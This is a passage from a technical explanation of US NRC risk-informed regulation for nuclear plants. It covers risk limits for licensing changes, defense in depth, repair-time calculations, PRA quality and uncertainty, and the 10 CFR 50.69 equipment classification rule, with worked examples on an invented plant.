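| Fails one time in two | 1.65×10⁻⁶ | 1.65×10⁻⁷ | CDF below 10⁻⁴, LERF below 10⁻⁵ |

The owner needs a figure for total CDF if the failure probability is above about 0.3, but normally doesn't need one if it is lower. Most of that probability concerns whether people can move a machine into place and connect it in time, in the dark, during an emergency. This is harder to estimate than the failure rate of a diesel. An owner who is confident in 0.2 and a reviewer who thinks 0.4 is more realistic could disagree for a long time, with no test to settle it.

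The rules for this kind of credit have become tighter. Under the 1998 guide, NRC staff would consider a compensating measure even if nobody could quantify its effect. Under Revision 3, the PRA should include any compensating measure that an owner proposes to counter the main contributors to risk and so help a request meet the limits. The owner therefore has to give a numerical estimate, which reviewers can challenge.

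A weakness that raises total CDF may not affect ΔCDF. Suppose the portable generator burns the same fuel as the diesels, so that bad fuel can disable all three. The blackout frequency is then 7.5×10⁻⁶ with monthly tests, as calculated earlier, and about 8.2×10⁻⁶ with tests every two months. The difference is still 6.6×10⁻⁷, the same as if the generator were fully independent, because the testing change doesn't affect the shared-cause term and it cancels in the subtraction.

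That result assumes that less frequent testing doesn't change the probability of the shared cause. But bad fuel also goes undiscovered for longer when nobody runs the diesels. If the shared-cause probability rises by a fifth along with everything else, from 0.002 to 0.0024, ΔCDF with an independent generator is 9×10⁻⁷, still just below 10⁻⁶. With the shared fuel, ΔCDF is about 1.9×10⁻⁶, and the owner once again needs a figure for total CDF. A change of 0.0004 in a probability that nobody can measure at a single plant therefore determines whether the risk increase counts as very small.

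Less testing can also be good for a diesel. Tests wear out the equipment, take it out of service, and sometimes end with a worker leaving a valve in the wrong position. PRAs usually include the downtime and such errors but not the wear. But lengthening the test interval past some point may make the equipment deteriorate faster, and in 2011 the NRC staff had no data on where that point lies. An analyst who assumes a constant failure rate is therefore assuming that the new interval hasn't passed it.

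### Seven considerations for defense in depth

An owner who passes the numerical test still has to deal with defense in depth. Revision 3 describes four layers: a robust plant design that makes accidents unlikely to begin, systems that prevent core damage if one does, a containment that holds the radioactive material, and measures that protect the public from a release, such as remote siting and evacuation. The owner evaluates a proposed change against seven considerations:

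1. A reasonable balance among the layers.
2. Design features that remain adequate, without too much reliance on programs and procedures to make up for weaker equipment.
3. Redundancy, independence and diversity that suit how often the plant will need a system and what happens if it fails.
4. Adequate defenses against common-cause failures.
5. Multiple barriers around the radioactive material.
6. Sufficient defenses against human error.
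7. The intent of the plant's design criteria.

For the diesel request, the second, fourth and sixth of these are the hardest to satisfy, and none has a numerical threshold. The owner would accept less reliable permanent equipment and rely on a portable generator that workers have to connect. The NRC staff prefer engineered systems, and they may regard a compensating program as excessive if it replaces an engineered means of performing a safety function. They don't forbid such a replacement, though, and their examples of compensating measures include temporary power supplies. The owner would also have to show that longer gaps between tests don't weaken the defenses against bad fuel, and that the workers on duty can connect the generator under pressure.

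PRA can help with some of them, for instance by showing which accident sequences a change affects. But the NRC staff insist that PRA results can't be the only basis for judging the balance among the layers, because defense in depth is supposed to protect against failures that nobody has thought of, which are by definition missing from the PRA. An owner who cited a low ΔCDF to prove a layer unnecessary would be relying on a calculation that omits some of the failures the layer is meant to protect against.

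This is stricter than the original, which had seven short bullet points on the same subjects. Under the 1998 guide, a comprehensive risk analysis could help determine how much defense in depth was appropriate, and traditional considerations took over when such an analysis was missing. Revision 3 is a little more relaxed about barriers, however. The 1998 test was that the independence of barriers "is not degraded", while Revision 3 treats complete independence as a goal that some accidents make impossible. For example, a ruptured steam generator tube can let radioactive coolant bypass the containment.

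While the new text was in draft, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents reactor owners, tried to soften it. The institute objected to calling the seven items "factors", because the Commission had said it did not want formal agency-wide criteria for defense in depth. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, the staff agreed and changed the word to "considerations". The institute also wanted to delete the item on design criteria. It called the item subjective, and redundant because the first principle already requires compliance with regulations. The staff refused because they believed an owner has to consider a criterion's purpose as well as whether the plant technically complies.

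In a third exchange, the institute asked whether minor impacts on several of the seven considerations could add up to a significant impact, and the staff answered that they could. The staff then wrote into the guide that a change passes if it has no significant impact on any one consideration "or" no significant collective impact. Read literally, this lets a change pass by meeting only one of the two tests, but the staff's answer makes it fairly clear that they meant to require both.

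I think this part of the guide is structured judgment. It requires an owner to address seven subjects in writing, so a reviewer can see what the owner overlooked. But two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the diesel request relies too much on the portable generator, and the guide gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

### Adding up many small increases

An owner can make more than one request, and twenty changes that each add 9×10⁻⁷ would together add 1.8×10⁻⁵, nearly twice the increase that the staff would normally refuse to consider in a single application. The 10⁻⁶ cutoff for very small increases matters most here, and the 1998 notice gives no earlier precedent for it.

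The staff deal with accumulated risk increases mainly by tracking them. With each application, the owner submits the calculated effect of every earlier change that went to the NRC for approval but is not yet in the plant's PRA. Once the PRA includes a change, its effect becomes part of the plant's total CDF. If a result comes close to a limit, the owner also has to discuss the trend in CDF and LERF. The guide limits accumulated increases through the total CDF of 10⁻⁴ rather than a separate numerical cap on their sum. This check is weakest for very small increases, because an owner asking for one doesn't normally have to calculate the total CDF.

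An owner can also combine several changes in one request and ask the staff to judge their net effect, which is useful when one change raises risk and another lowers it. If the owner of the invented plant bought the portable generator as part of the diesel request, the blackout frequency would go from 1.35×10⁻⁵ to 0.2 × 1.68×10⁻⁵, or about 3.4×10⁻⁶. The package would lower CDF by about 10⁻⁵, even though it includes the same reduction in testing as before. The owner still has to quantify each change separately and address its uncertainty.

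The staff limit how an owner can offset a risk increase with reductions elsewhere. A package of changes that includes an increase should not raise the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, create significant new ones, or turn minor ones into major ones. An owner also should not offset an increase in fairly likely accidents with an improvement against unlikely ones, such as those caused by earthquakes. Suppose the owner relaxed diesel testing, adding 3.3×10⁻⁶, and strengthened a water tank against earthquakes, for a calculated reduction of 5×10⁻⁶. The calculated total would fall, but the staff would have good reason to object, because the blackout risk would definitely go up while the benefit would depend on estimates of rare earthquakes.

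After approval, the owner monitors the equipment to check that it performs as the analysis assumed. The staff worry most about changes that affect a large class of equipment, because unexpected deterioration could then cause many failures, including common-cause failures. Where uncertainty is high, the staff expect the owner to phase in the change. When something fails, the owner should find the cause and consider whether similar components elsewhere have the same problem.

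Monitoring detects large errors much better than small ones. Distinguishing a failure probability of 0.06 from 0.05 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 2,000 attempts to run a diesel. Two diesels tested every two months provide 12 attempts a year, so the plant would need more than 160 years, which is too long for its own test record to confirm the number its request depended on. If the failure probability jumped to 0.3, the owner would see three or four failures in a typical year and notice quickly. Pooling data from many plants helps detect smaller errors, and the staff encourage owners to coordinate their monitoring with industry-wide programs.

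### Fewer pipe inspections and longer repairs

Owners have used this approach for pipe inspections, tests and repair times, among other things. Pipe inspection is perhaps the most intuitive example. NRC regulations incorporate an engineering code that specifies how much piping workers must inspect and how often. Regulatory Guide 1.178, a companion to 1.174, covers using PRA to change the inspection program.

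To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of 200 welds would break once in a million years, and a break would lead to core damage one time in a thousand. Each weld contributes 10⁻⁹ a year to CDF, and all 200 together contribute 2×10⁻⁷. If ending their inspections tripled the break frequency, ΔCDF would be 4×10⁻⁷, a very small increase. One weld in a corrosive spot that would break once in 10,000 years contributes 10⁻⁷, as much as a hundred of the others. Inspectors can skip many of the ordinary welds, receive less radiation, and spend more time on the weld in the corrosive spot, but only if somebody knows which spots are corrosive.

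Decisions about repair times rely more on calculation. A completion time is the longest that a plant's technical specifications allow equipment to be out of service, and an owner who exceeds it generally has to shut the reactor down. The NRC has granted longer completion times based partly on PRA since the mid-1980s, according to its Regulatory Guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011). In comments on the draft of that revision, owners' representatives called the guide's subject one of the most successful applications of the 1995 policy.

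An annual average can hide a short period of high risk, so analysts also calculate the added probability of core damage during a single outage:

added probability = (CDF with the equipment out − normal CDF) × length of the outage

The limits are 10⁻⁶ for core damage and 10⁻⁷ for a large early release. With one diesel at the invented plant out for planned maintenance, a blackout requires only that the other one fail, with a probability of 0.05 + 0.002. The CDF from blackouts during the outage is 0.03 × 0.052 × 0.1, or 1.56×10⁻⁴ a year, more than eleven times the normal figure. If the owner wants to extend the completion time from three days to seven, the added probability is

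(1.56×10⁻⁴ − 1.35×10⁻⁵) × 7/365 = 2.7×10⁻⁶

This is too high, but full credit for an independent portable generator cuts it to 5.5×10⁻⁷, which is acceptable. The owner also has to check the yearly average. If each diesel has one such outage a year and each outage lasts four days longer than before, ΔCDF with the generator credited is about 6×10⁻⁷, which is a very small increase.

The added risk also depends on why the diesel is out. If it failed, whatever broke it may also have affected the other one. In this example, the chance that the second diesel fails, given that the first has, is 0.0045 ÷ 0.052, or about 0.087. The added probability over seven days, with the generator credited, rises to about 9×10⁻⁷, barely within the limit. The NRC staff therefore want owners to be able to distinguish repairs from planned maintenance in their common-cause models.

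The standard calculation also leaves out a benefit of longer completion times, which is that they avoid some reactor shutdowns. Shutting down has risks of its own, especially if the plant needs the broken equipment to do it. Most analysts ignore this benefit or mention it only as an extra argument for the change.

NRC staff argue that these results are relatively insensitive to uncertainty, because a longer repair exposes the plant to more of a familiar risk and introduces no new kind of failure. That is reasonable for accident types missing from the analysis, but it doesn't address wrong inputs. If the grid fails twice as often as the analyst assumed, the added probability doubles too.

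To get the extension, the owner may offer compensating measures, such as testing the working diesel before starting maintenance on the other. The staff will count only measures the owner is not already taking credit for. An approved measure becomes part of the plant's licensing basis, so an owner who gets a longer repair time partly because of a portable generator has to keep the generator.

The owner also has to check the plant's actual condition. Before planned maintenance, staff assess the combined risk of all the equipment that will be out of service, and they reassess it if something else breaks. Running for seven days without a diesel generator may be acceptable on its own but too risky while the portable generator is also disassembled.

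With risk-managed completion times, the owner calculates the allowed repair time from whatever is out of service at that moment, up to a fixed maximum called a backstop. Suppose the limit on added core damage probability is 10⁻⁵ and the backstop is 30 days. With one diesel out and the portable generator available, the calculation alone would allow about 128 days, so the backstop applies. If the generator were also out from the beginning, the calculated limit would be about 24 days. Without the backstop, an owner could run the plant for months without a safety system, relying on a PRA that may have left something out. The current revision of Regulatory Guide 1.177, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), distinguishes temporary extensions from permanent ones and from changes to these maximum times.

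## How a risk model qualifies for use and how its uncertainty is handled, 1998 onward

The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 apply to risk estimates the plant owner calculates. An owner could get a lower ΔCDF by leaving out earthquakes or assuming a more reliable diesel generator, so the NRC also has to judge the PRA. Its staff set out an approach to PRA quality in 2000. In 2004 they added a phased plan that let owners keep using their existing methods until the necessary guidance was available.

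The NRC's current guidance for ordinary water-cooled reactors is *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200. Under this guide, a PRA's acceptability depends on its scope, technical elements, level of detail, and how closely it represents the actual plant. The NRC's counterpart for other reactors, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), is still a trial guide.

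### What an acceptable PRA contains

A PRA's scope is the set of hazards and operating conditions it models. The limits on CDF and LERF assume a full-scope PRA, which covers equipment failures, internal floods and fires, earthquakes, high winds and external floods, both at power and during shutdown. Many PRAs cover less. Analysts may drop a hazard after a simple calculation, for instance if its CDF stays below 10⁻⁶ a year even under pessimistic assumptions. That is reasonable for one hazard, but ten hazards just under the cutoff would together add almost 10⁻⁵ a year, a tenth of the limit on total CDF.

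The technical elements are the analyses that make up the model, such as those of initiating events, accident sequences, failure data, human error and success criteria. Success criteria specify how much equipment is enough to keep the core safe. At the invented plant, one success criterion is that either diesel can run all the safety equipment.

The model also needs enough detail to show the effect of the proposed change. Analysts don't normally include pipe failures in a PRA, but an owner who wants to inspect pipes less often has to add them. A PRA can therefore meet the industry's usual standard and still be unfit for a particular request.

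Analysts check that the PRA represents the plant as built and operated by walking through the buildings and comparing what they see with the model's inputs. They update the model when equipment, procedures or failure records change. An owner who has modified the plant but not the PRA has to show that the difference doesn't affect the result. Owners with combined licenses, which cover both construction and operation, must upgrade their PRAs every four years.

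How good a PRA has to be depends on how much the decision relies on it. NRC staff ask less of the PRA if the change lowers risk or raises it very little, or if the owner can justify the change mostly with traditional engineering. Commission policy since 2004 has been firmer about hazards missing from the PRA. If a hazard would affect the decision and the staff have endorsed a PRA standard for it, the owner should use a PRA that meets the standard.

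This sliding scale is sensible but partly circular. An owner often uses the same PRA whose quality is in question to determine that an increase in risk is very small. A model that omits an important accident can produce a small ΔCDF, which then becomes a reason to hold the model to a lower standard.

### The industry standard and peer review

In Regulatory Guide 1.200, NRC staff endorse, with exceptions, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society issued in 2009. It specifies what a PRA must include but not how to do the work. It covers a Level 1 PRA and the part of Level 2 needed for LERF, and only for a reactor at power. For many requirements there are three capability categories, which differ in detail, realism and use of the plant's own data. The requirements for failure data show the difference:

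| Capability category | Estimates of failure probabilities | Treatment of their uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| I | Single values, often from generic data | A range or a description in words |
| II | Mean values for significant events | Probability distributions for significant events |
| III | Mean values for all events | Probability distributions for all events |

Category II represents current good practice, and the staff expect it to be enough for most requests. A PRA is graded on each requirement separately rather than overall, so it can meet Category II for one requirement and only Category I for another. It can meet a requirement despite a few isolated mistakes, but the owner still has to correct them or show that they are irrelevant.

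A peer review team then checks the PRA against the standard. Reviewers may not assess work that they or their direct supervisors did or supervised, and they should have experience doing the kind of analysis they review, not just reviewing it. They examine the methods and assumptions, compare the results with those for similar plants, and do their own walkdowns where the layout matters. Reactor owners' groups and other industry organizations developed the review process and have run it for years.

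The reviewers record problems as "facts and observations". An owner may use a PRA that still has open findings, but must explain how they affect the request. A separate independent assessment can close a finding. Since May 2017, when the NRC accepted the industry's closure process, owners who follow it have not had to submit closed findings with later applications. The rules for newly developed methods are stricter. If a review leaves even one significant finding open on a new method, the owner can't use that method in a licensing PRA without taking the matter to the NRC.

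Industry reviewers do much of the detailed checking, and NRC staff concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns, though they can still audit the work. This saves a lot of effort because several requests can use the same reviewed PRA. But an error shared across the industry, such as a widely accepted but wrong assumption about how a component fails, could pass both the standard and the review.

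In 2017 Westinghouse, which designs reactors, objected to a sentence in the draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174 that called peer review important in "ensuring PRA acceptability". Westinghouse argued that peer reviewers can tell whether a PRA meets the standard in general, but that some requests need more detail than the standard does and some need less. The NRC staff changed the sentence to call peer review "an important consideration".

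In the same round of comments, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the staff to delete the word "correctly" from the statement that a PRA should be performed correctly and consistently with accepted practices. The staff agreed, although the word still appears in one place in the final guide. A peer review against a standard is much better at establishing whether a PRA is consistent with accepted practices than whether it was performed correctly.

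### Uncertain inputs

Even a correctly performed PRA is uncertain. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, also known as NUREG-1855, divide this uncertainty into three types:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of inputs, such as how often a diesel fails.
- Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something when experts disagree, such as how the seals on a reactor coolant pump behave after they lose cooling.
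- Completeness uncertainty comes from accident causes that the model leaves out.

All three concern gaps in knowledge. They are separate from the randomness of accidents, which the PRA already expresses as frequencies and probabilities.

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest to handle. Analysts give each input a probability distribution based on failure records or expert judgment, and often combine industry data with the plant's own. For example, if the industry data count as one failure in 20 attempts and the plant has had one failure in 40, the combined estimate is two failures in 60, or about 0.033 per attempt. A computer then draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution for that frequency.

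Analysts can easily make the mistake of multiplying two components' mean failure probabilities when both were estimated from the same data. Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same type to fail, each with a mean failure probability of 0.001. Multiplying the means gives 10⁻⁶, but both estimates come from the same records, so if one is too low, the other is too.

In a simple version, both valves have the same true failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019, so its mean is 0.001. The chance that both valves fail is 10⁻⁸ at the lower value and 3.6×10⁻⁶ at the higher value, for an average of 1.8×10⁻⁶. That is nearly twice the square of the mean, because the higher value raises the average much more than the lower value reduces it.

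The effect is larger with the log-normal distributions that analysts often use. An error factor of 10 means that the 95th percentile is ten times the median. On a bell curve the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

If p is the failure probability and μ is the mean of its logarithm, then

mean of p = exp(μ + σ²/2)

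mean of p² = exp(2μ + 2σ²)

mean of p² ÷ (mean of p)² = exp(σ²) = exp(1.96) ≈ 7.1

The average chance that both valves fail is therefore about 7×10⁻⁶, seven times the product of the means. With three such valves, the average chance that all three fail is more than 300 times the cube of the mean.

Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from common-cause failure because it arises even if nothing physical connects the two valves, and modeling one effect does not account for the other. To include the correlation, the analyst has the computer draw one value for the whole group of valves in each repetition. Ignoring it can also remove accidents from the results. PRA software discards failure combinations below a cutoff frequency, so with a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹, it would drop a two-valve combination calculated at 5×10⁻¹² even though the correct frequency is 3.5×10⁻¹¹.

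The correlation can change how a proposal is classified. In the diesel-testing example, the owner who credited the portable generator had a ΔCDF of 6.6×10⁻⁷, which counts as very small. Suppose the two diesels share one uncertain failure probability with an error factor of only 3, and the same relative uncertainty applies before and after the change. The ratio is then about 1.56, and ΔCDF rises to 1.03×10⁻⁶, just over the boundary. An owner may skip the full calculation after showing that the correlation is unimportant, but Drouin and colleagues note that this can take as much work as the calculation itself.

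### Means or upper percentiles

The NRC compares the mean of the CDF distribution with the limit. Drouin and colleagues summarize a December 1997 staff paper that gives some of the reasons. The safety goals and the limits derived from them are meant to be compared with means, so comparing them with a higher percentile would tighten them without anyone having decided to. The mean also fits standard decision theory, and it reflects uncertainty because a longer upper tail raises it. The staff found that the mean in typical PRAs lies around the 70th to 80th percentile, so it is already somewhat cautious.

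Means are also convenient because an owner can add the mean CDFs from fires, floods and earthquakes to get the mean total CDF, but adding their 95th percentiles generally overstates the 95th percentile of the total. For a fleet of reactors, the sum of the mean CDFs is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year.

The argument for an upper percentile is that a safety limit should give confidence about each plant. Two plants with a mean CDF of 8×10⁻⁵ both pass the test of 10⁻⁴. If their distributions are log-normal, they look like this:

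| Error factor | Median CDF | Mean CDF | 95th percentile | Chance that CDF exceeds 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4×10⁻⁵ | 8×10⁻⁵ | 1.9×10⁻⁴ | 25 percent |
| 10 | 3.0×10⁻⁵ | 8×10⁻⁵ | 3.0×10⁻⁴ | 20 percent |

By the analysts' own figures, each plant has at least a one-in-five chance of being over the limit, which is hard to call high confidence. The means also don't show that analysts know much less about one plant than the other. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that the mean, like any single figure, loses some of the information in the distribution. The mean can also depend heavily on the extreme tail, where there are few or no data. With an error factor of 10, the top 5 percent of the distribution accounts for about 40 percent of the mean.

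For a log-normal distribution, the 95th percentile is at most about 3.9 times the mean, so testing the 95th percentile instead of the mean would be at most like dividing the limit by four. For extremely wide distributions, with error factors above about 220, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, and the percentile test would be more lenient.

Using the 95th percentile would not give 95 percent confidence in the true CDF either, because the distribution includes uncertain inputs and the few modeling disputes that analysts have expressed as probabilities, but not accidents that nobody modeled. The mean omits those accidents too. The NRC's choice of the mean is therefore defensible for the uncertainties in the distribution, provided that owners also examine the remaining modeling disputes and the unmodeled accidents, which could change the CDF estimate by more than a factor of four.

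### Disputed assumptions

When experts disagree about how to model something, analysts sometimes include several models and weight each by how likely they think it is to be right, as they commonly do for earthquake frequencies. More often they pick one model and then run sensitivity studies, which repeat the calculation with different assumptions. The owner has to test only reasonable alternatives, meaning those that the technical community broadly accepts and that have at least as sound a basis as the original assumption.

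The original diesel request, without the portable generator, shows why these studies are useful. The alternatives below are invented, like the plant.

| Assumption | Blackout frequency with monthly tests | ΔCDF from testing every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.35×10⁻⁵ | 3.3×10⁻⁶ |
| Shared-cause probability of 0.004 instead of 0.002 | 1.95×10⁻⁵ | 3.3×10⁻⁶ |
| Power comes back too late one time in five instead of one in ten | 2.7×10⁻⁵ | 6.6×10⁻⁶ |
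| The plant needs both diesels | 3.0×10⁻⁴ | 5.7×10⁻⁵ |
| Testing has no effect on failure probability | 1.35×10⁻⁵ | 0 |

The NRC staff generally want the result to stay in the same acceptance region under each reasonable alternative. It stays there under the alternatives for shared-cause probability and power recovery, so the staff can decide without settling either dispute. If the plant needed both diesels, the request would be well above the level the staff would normally consider. If there were serious doubt about whether one diesel is enough, the owner would have to resolve it, perhaps by measuring the electrical load.

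The last row concerns consensus models, which have a published basis, have passed peer review, and are in wide use. The NRC has accepted them for particular kinds of request, and owners who use one may not need a sensitivity study. But whether a consensus model is suitable depends on the question an owner is using it to answer. One example from the staff is a constant probability that standby equipment will fail when called on. This is fine for many purposes, but if the model uses a single constant for the diesel generators, the calculation leaves out the time between tests, so testing them less often would appear to add no risk.

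### Missing accidents

Completeness uncertainty includes both omissions that analysts know about and those they don't. A known omission might be earthquakes, accidents during shutdown, or fires that an earthquake starts. The owner can extend the PRA to cover it, show with a pessimistic calculation that its risk is too small to matter, or accept a tighter limit. For example, the LERF limit isn't practical during shutdown work that leaves the containment open, so owners may instead hold total CDF to about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the usual limit.

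A pessimistic calculation often works better for a change in risk than for the total. Suppose the invented plant's PRA leaves out earthquakes, and that one strong enough to cut off the grid for days strikes once in 10,000 years. The worst case for the testing request is an earthquake that wrecks one diesel and spares the other, because the plant then depends on a single machine whose failure probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.06. If every such earthquake did this, and power never came back in time, the added ΔCDF would be

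10⁻⁴ × (0.06 − 0.05) = 10⁻⁶ a year

That brings ΔCDF without the portable generator to 4.3×10⁻⁶, which is still a small increase. But the owner also has to show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴. If every such earthquake damaged the core, earthquakes alone would contribute 10⁻⁴, so the owner can't use the pessimistic calculation to show this. The owner would need a more realistic analysis, probably an earthquake PRA.

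Another option is to design the change so that it doesn't affect the accidents the PRA leaves out. If the PRA covers only operation at power, the owner could test both diesels just before each shutdown and then go back to monthly tests until the reactor restarts. This wouldn't work for earthquakes, because nobody can predict one in time to restore the old test schedule.

None of these methods works for accidents that nobody has thought of. For those, NRC staff rely on defense in depth, safety margins and monitoring after the change.

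Analysts recognize some omissions from risk models but don't agree on how to model them. Drouin and colleagues give aging and organizational factors as examples. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC staff concede that nobody can currently make an explicit assessment of how organizational performance affects a plant's actual risk. The same managers oversee the diesels, the portable generator and the workers who have to connect it, so poor management can make all of them less reliable at once. If it tripled each of the three machines' probability of failure, the chance of losing all three through separate failures would be 27 times as high. Past failure records include some effects of poor management, but analysts can't tell from them which plant is about to become badly run.

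## Sorting equipment by risk: the 10 CFR 50.69 classification rule, 1998 onward

A longer test interval or repair time gives an owner relief for one kind of equipment. Special treatment applies to everything a plant classifies as safety-related, often thousands of parts, whether or not they matter much to the plant's calculated risk. It is also expensive. A supplier quoted the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, $34,000 for a pair of safety-related flow guides for a valve, when identical commercial ones cost $842. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* gives that example and lists these prices from the Surry plant:

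| Part | Safety-related | Commercial, then qualified by the owner | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch gate valve | $7,000 | $800 | $130 |
| 6-inch gate valve | $15,000 | $2,600 | $600 |
| 36-inch butterfly valve | $36,000 | $13,000 | $9,500 |

Owners could already buy a commercial part and qualify it for safety-related use themselves, which removed most of the price difference for these valves.

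The extra money pays mainly for evidence that equipment would work in an accident. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), many special treatment requirements exist because direct tests could not show this. Nobody can, for example, put a plant through a severe earthquake to see whether its valves still open. The NRC instead required particular inspection methods, qualified staff, independent oversight and extensive documentation.

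### From South Texas to a general rule

In March 1996 the owner of South Texas asked to relax quality assurance for safety-related equipment that ranked low in its PRA. The NRC agreed in November 1997, but the owner saved less than it had hoped because replacement parts that no longer needed the strictest quality assurance still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure equipment. In July 1999 the owner asked for an exemption from nearly all of these rules, and the NRC granted it in August 2001. By April 2002 the plant had saved about $300,000 in labor and $60,000 in parts by cutting back preventive maintenance. The owner had predicted savings of several million dollars a year once it used the exemption fully.

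NRC staff had proposed a general version in December 1998, and the Commission adopted it in November 2004 as 10 CFR 50.69. The rule is voluntary, and an owner who wants to use it applies once for a license amendment, in which the NRC approves the sorting process rather than each result. The owner can then sort any system in the plant without further approval. It has to sort whole systems, because someone who looked only at selected parts could miss a function they share.

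An association of Westinghouse reactor owners estimated that the rule would cost $2.4 million to implement at a single-reactor site and save about $1.1 million a year. NRC staff expected four applications, one a year, but the first approval under the rule came only in December 2014, for the pilot plant, Vogtle in Georgia. Other owners followed. *Comparison and Examples of Risk-informed Safety Classification in Different Countries* (Helander, 2024) reports that the US method was in wide use by 2024. The rule was still in force in July 2026.

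### The four classes

The old division between safety-related and other equipment stays, and the owner adds a second one. A function is safety-significant if losing it could do serious harm to defense in depth, safety margin or risk. Combining the two divisions gives four risk-informed safety classes (RISC), which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* defines as follows:

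| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-significant | RISC-1: keeps all special treatment | RISC-2: must perform as well as the PRA assumes |
| Low significance | RISC-3: loses most special treatment | RISC-4: loses any special treatment it had under the listed rules |

The performance requirement for RISC-2 applies to RISC-1 as well. For RISC-3 equipment, the owner no longer has to comply with

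- the NRC's quality assurance program for safety-related equipment,
- the rules for proving that electrical equipment survives heat, steam and radiation,
- qualification tests and prescribed engineering methods for earthquakes,
- the engineering code's testing program, and its inspection and repair rules for piping and vessels outside the reactor coolant boundary,
- quality standards for some electrical components,
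- most of the NRC's rule on monitoring maintenance,
- leak tests for certain small or otherwise protected containment valves and penetrations, and
- requirements to report failures and defects to the NRC.

RISC-3 equipment has to stay in the plant and keep its design functions. A valve in a room that could fill with steam must still be able to work in steam, but the owner doesn't need a qualification test to prove it. The owner needs "reasonable confidence" that it would work, which the NRC describes as somewhat less confidence than special treatment provides. The owner must still inspect and test the equipment periodically, but can choose the methods. The owner also has to fix defects promptly and, for serious ones, find the cause and prevent a repeat.

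State officials and public interest groups wanted the NRC to review each owner's plans for RISC-3 equipment in advance. The agency declined, arguing that each part had little significance on its own and that inspectors could check the plans later.

### Two measures of importance

Most of the sorting method comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), known as NEI 00-04. The NRC accepted it for trial use, with clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006).

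The owner begins with importance measures, numbers showing how much of the calculated risk depends on one component. The guideline relies on two of them. Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) is the share of CDF that comes from accidents in which the component fails. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is how many times higher CDF would be if the component were certain to fail:

F-V = CDF from accidents that include the component's failure ÷ total CDF

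RAW = CDF with the component failed ÷ total CDF

Suppose the invented plant has a total CDF of 3×10⁻⁵ a year, including 1.35×10⁻⁵ from blackouts. Accidents in which one diesel fails independently, and so does the other, contribute 7.5×10⁻⁶, so the F-V of that failure is 0.25. The guideline also counts common-cause failures, which contribute another 6×10⁻⁶, or 0.20, for a total of 0.45. If the diesel were certain to fail, the blackout frequency would be 1.56×10⁻⁴, the figure from the maintenance example. Adding the 1.65×10⁻⁵ from all other accidents gives

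RAW = (1.56×10⁻⁴ + 1.65×10⁻⁵) ÷ 3×10⁻⁵ = 5.75

Another example is a safety-related valve that opens a backup water supply and fails once in 1,000 attempts. Its failure leads to core damage only after other failures that together occur 2×10⁻⁵ times a year. The valve therefore contributes 2×10⁻⁸ a year to CDF, so its F-V is about 0.0007. If it were certain to fail, CDF would rise by nearly 2×10⁻⁵ a year, giving a RAW of 1.67. The plant has no other valve like it, so there is no common-cause failure to consider.

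| Measure | Safety-significant if above | Diesel | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-V, summed over all ways of failing | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.0007 |
| RAW, one component failed | 2 | 5.75 | 1.67 |
| RAW, common-cause failure of the group | 20 | About 100 | Not applicable |

A component that exceeds any one threshold counts as safety-significant, so the diesel stays in RISC-1, and the valve, which exceeds none, becomes a candidate for RISC-3. The owner repeats the test for large early release frequency (LERF).

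The two measures are related. For a single failure with probability p,

RAW = 1 + F-V × (1 − p) ÷ p

A very reliable part can therefore have a tiny F-V and a large RAW. If p is 10⁻⁵, an F-V of 0.0001 corresponds to a RAW of 11. The part may be reliable partly because of special treatment, and an owner who looked only at F-V might remove that treatment.

A component can also exceed the F-V threshold when the values for its different ways of failing are added together. In one of the guideline's examples, a valve has six such values, none above 0.004, but their sum is 0.0108, more than twice the threshold.

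The same calculation can also add to the owner's duties. Suppose the owner credits the portable generator with a failure probability of 0.2. Total CDF falls to about 1.9×10⁻⁵, and the generator's own F-V is 0.14, so it becomes RISC-2. The owner then needs a sound technical basis for the 0.2 and has to monitor the generator's performance. The NRC had a good reason to insist on these duties, although industry commenters called them an unnecessary burden. Crediting the generator also cuts each diesel's RAW from 5.75 to about 2.5. Equipment can rank low because the PRA assumes that something else will work, so somebody has to make sure that the other equipment does work.

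Both measures are relative, which is a weakness. At this plant, an F-V of 0.005 corresponds to 1.5×10⁻⁷ core-damaging accidents a year. At a plant with a CDF of 9×10⁻⁵, it corresponds to 4.5×10⁻⁷, so equipment at a riskier plant can contribute more absolute risk and still be classified as unimportant. A pessimistic estimate for one kind of failure also makes everything else look less important. Analysts therefore repeat the ranking with human error and common-cause failure probabilities at both the high and low ends of their ranges, and once with no equipment out for maintenance.

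### Hazards without a PRA

The rule requires a peer-reviewed PRA only for accidents that start inside the plant while it is running at full power. States and public interest groups wanted a PRA that covered all hazards and operating conditions, but the NRC decided that the narrower PRA was enough because the sorting process has to consider the other hazards in some form.

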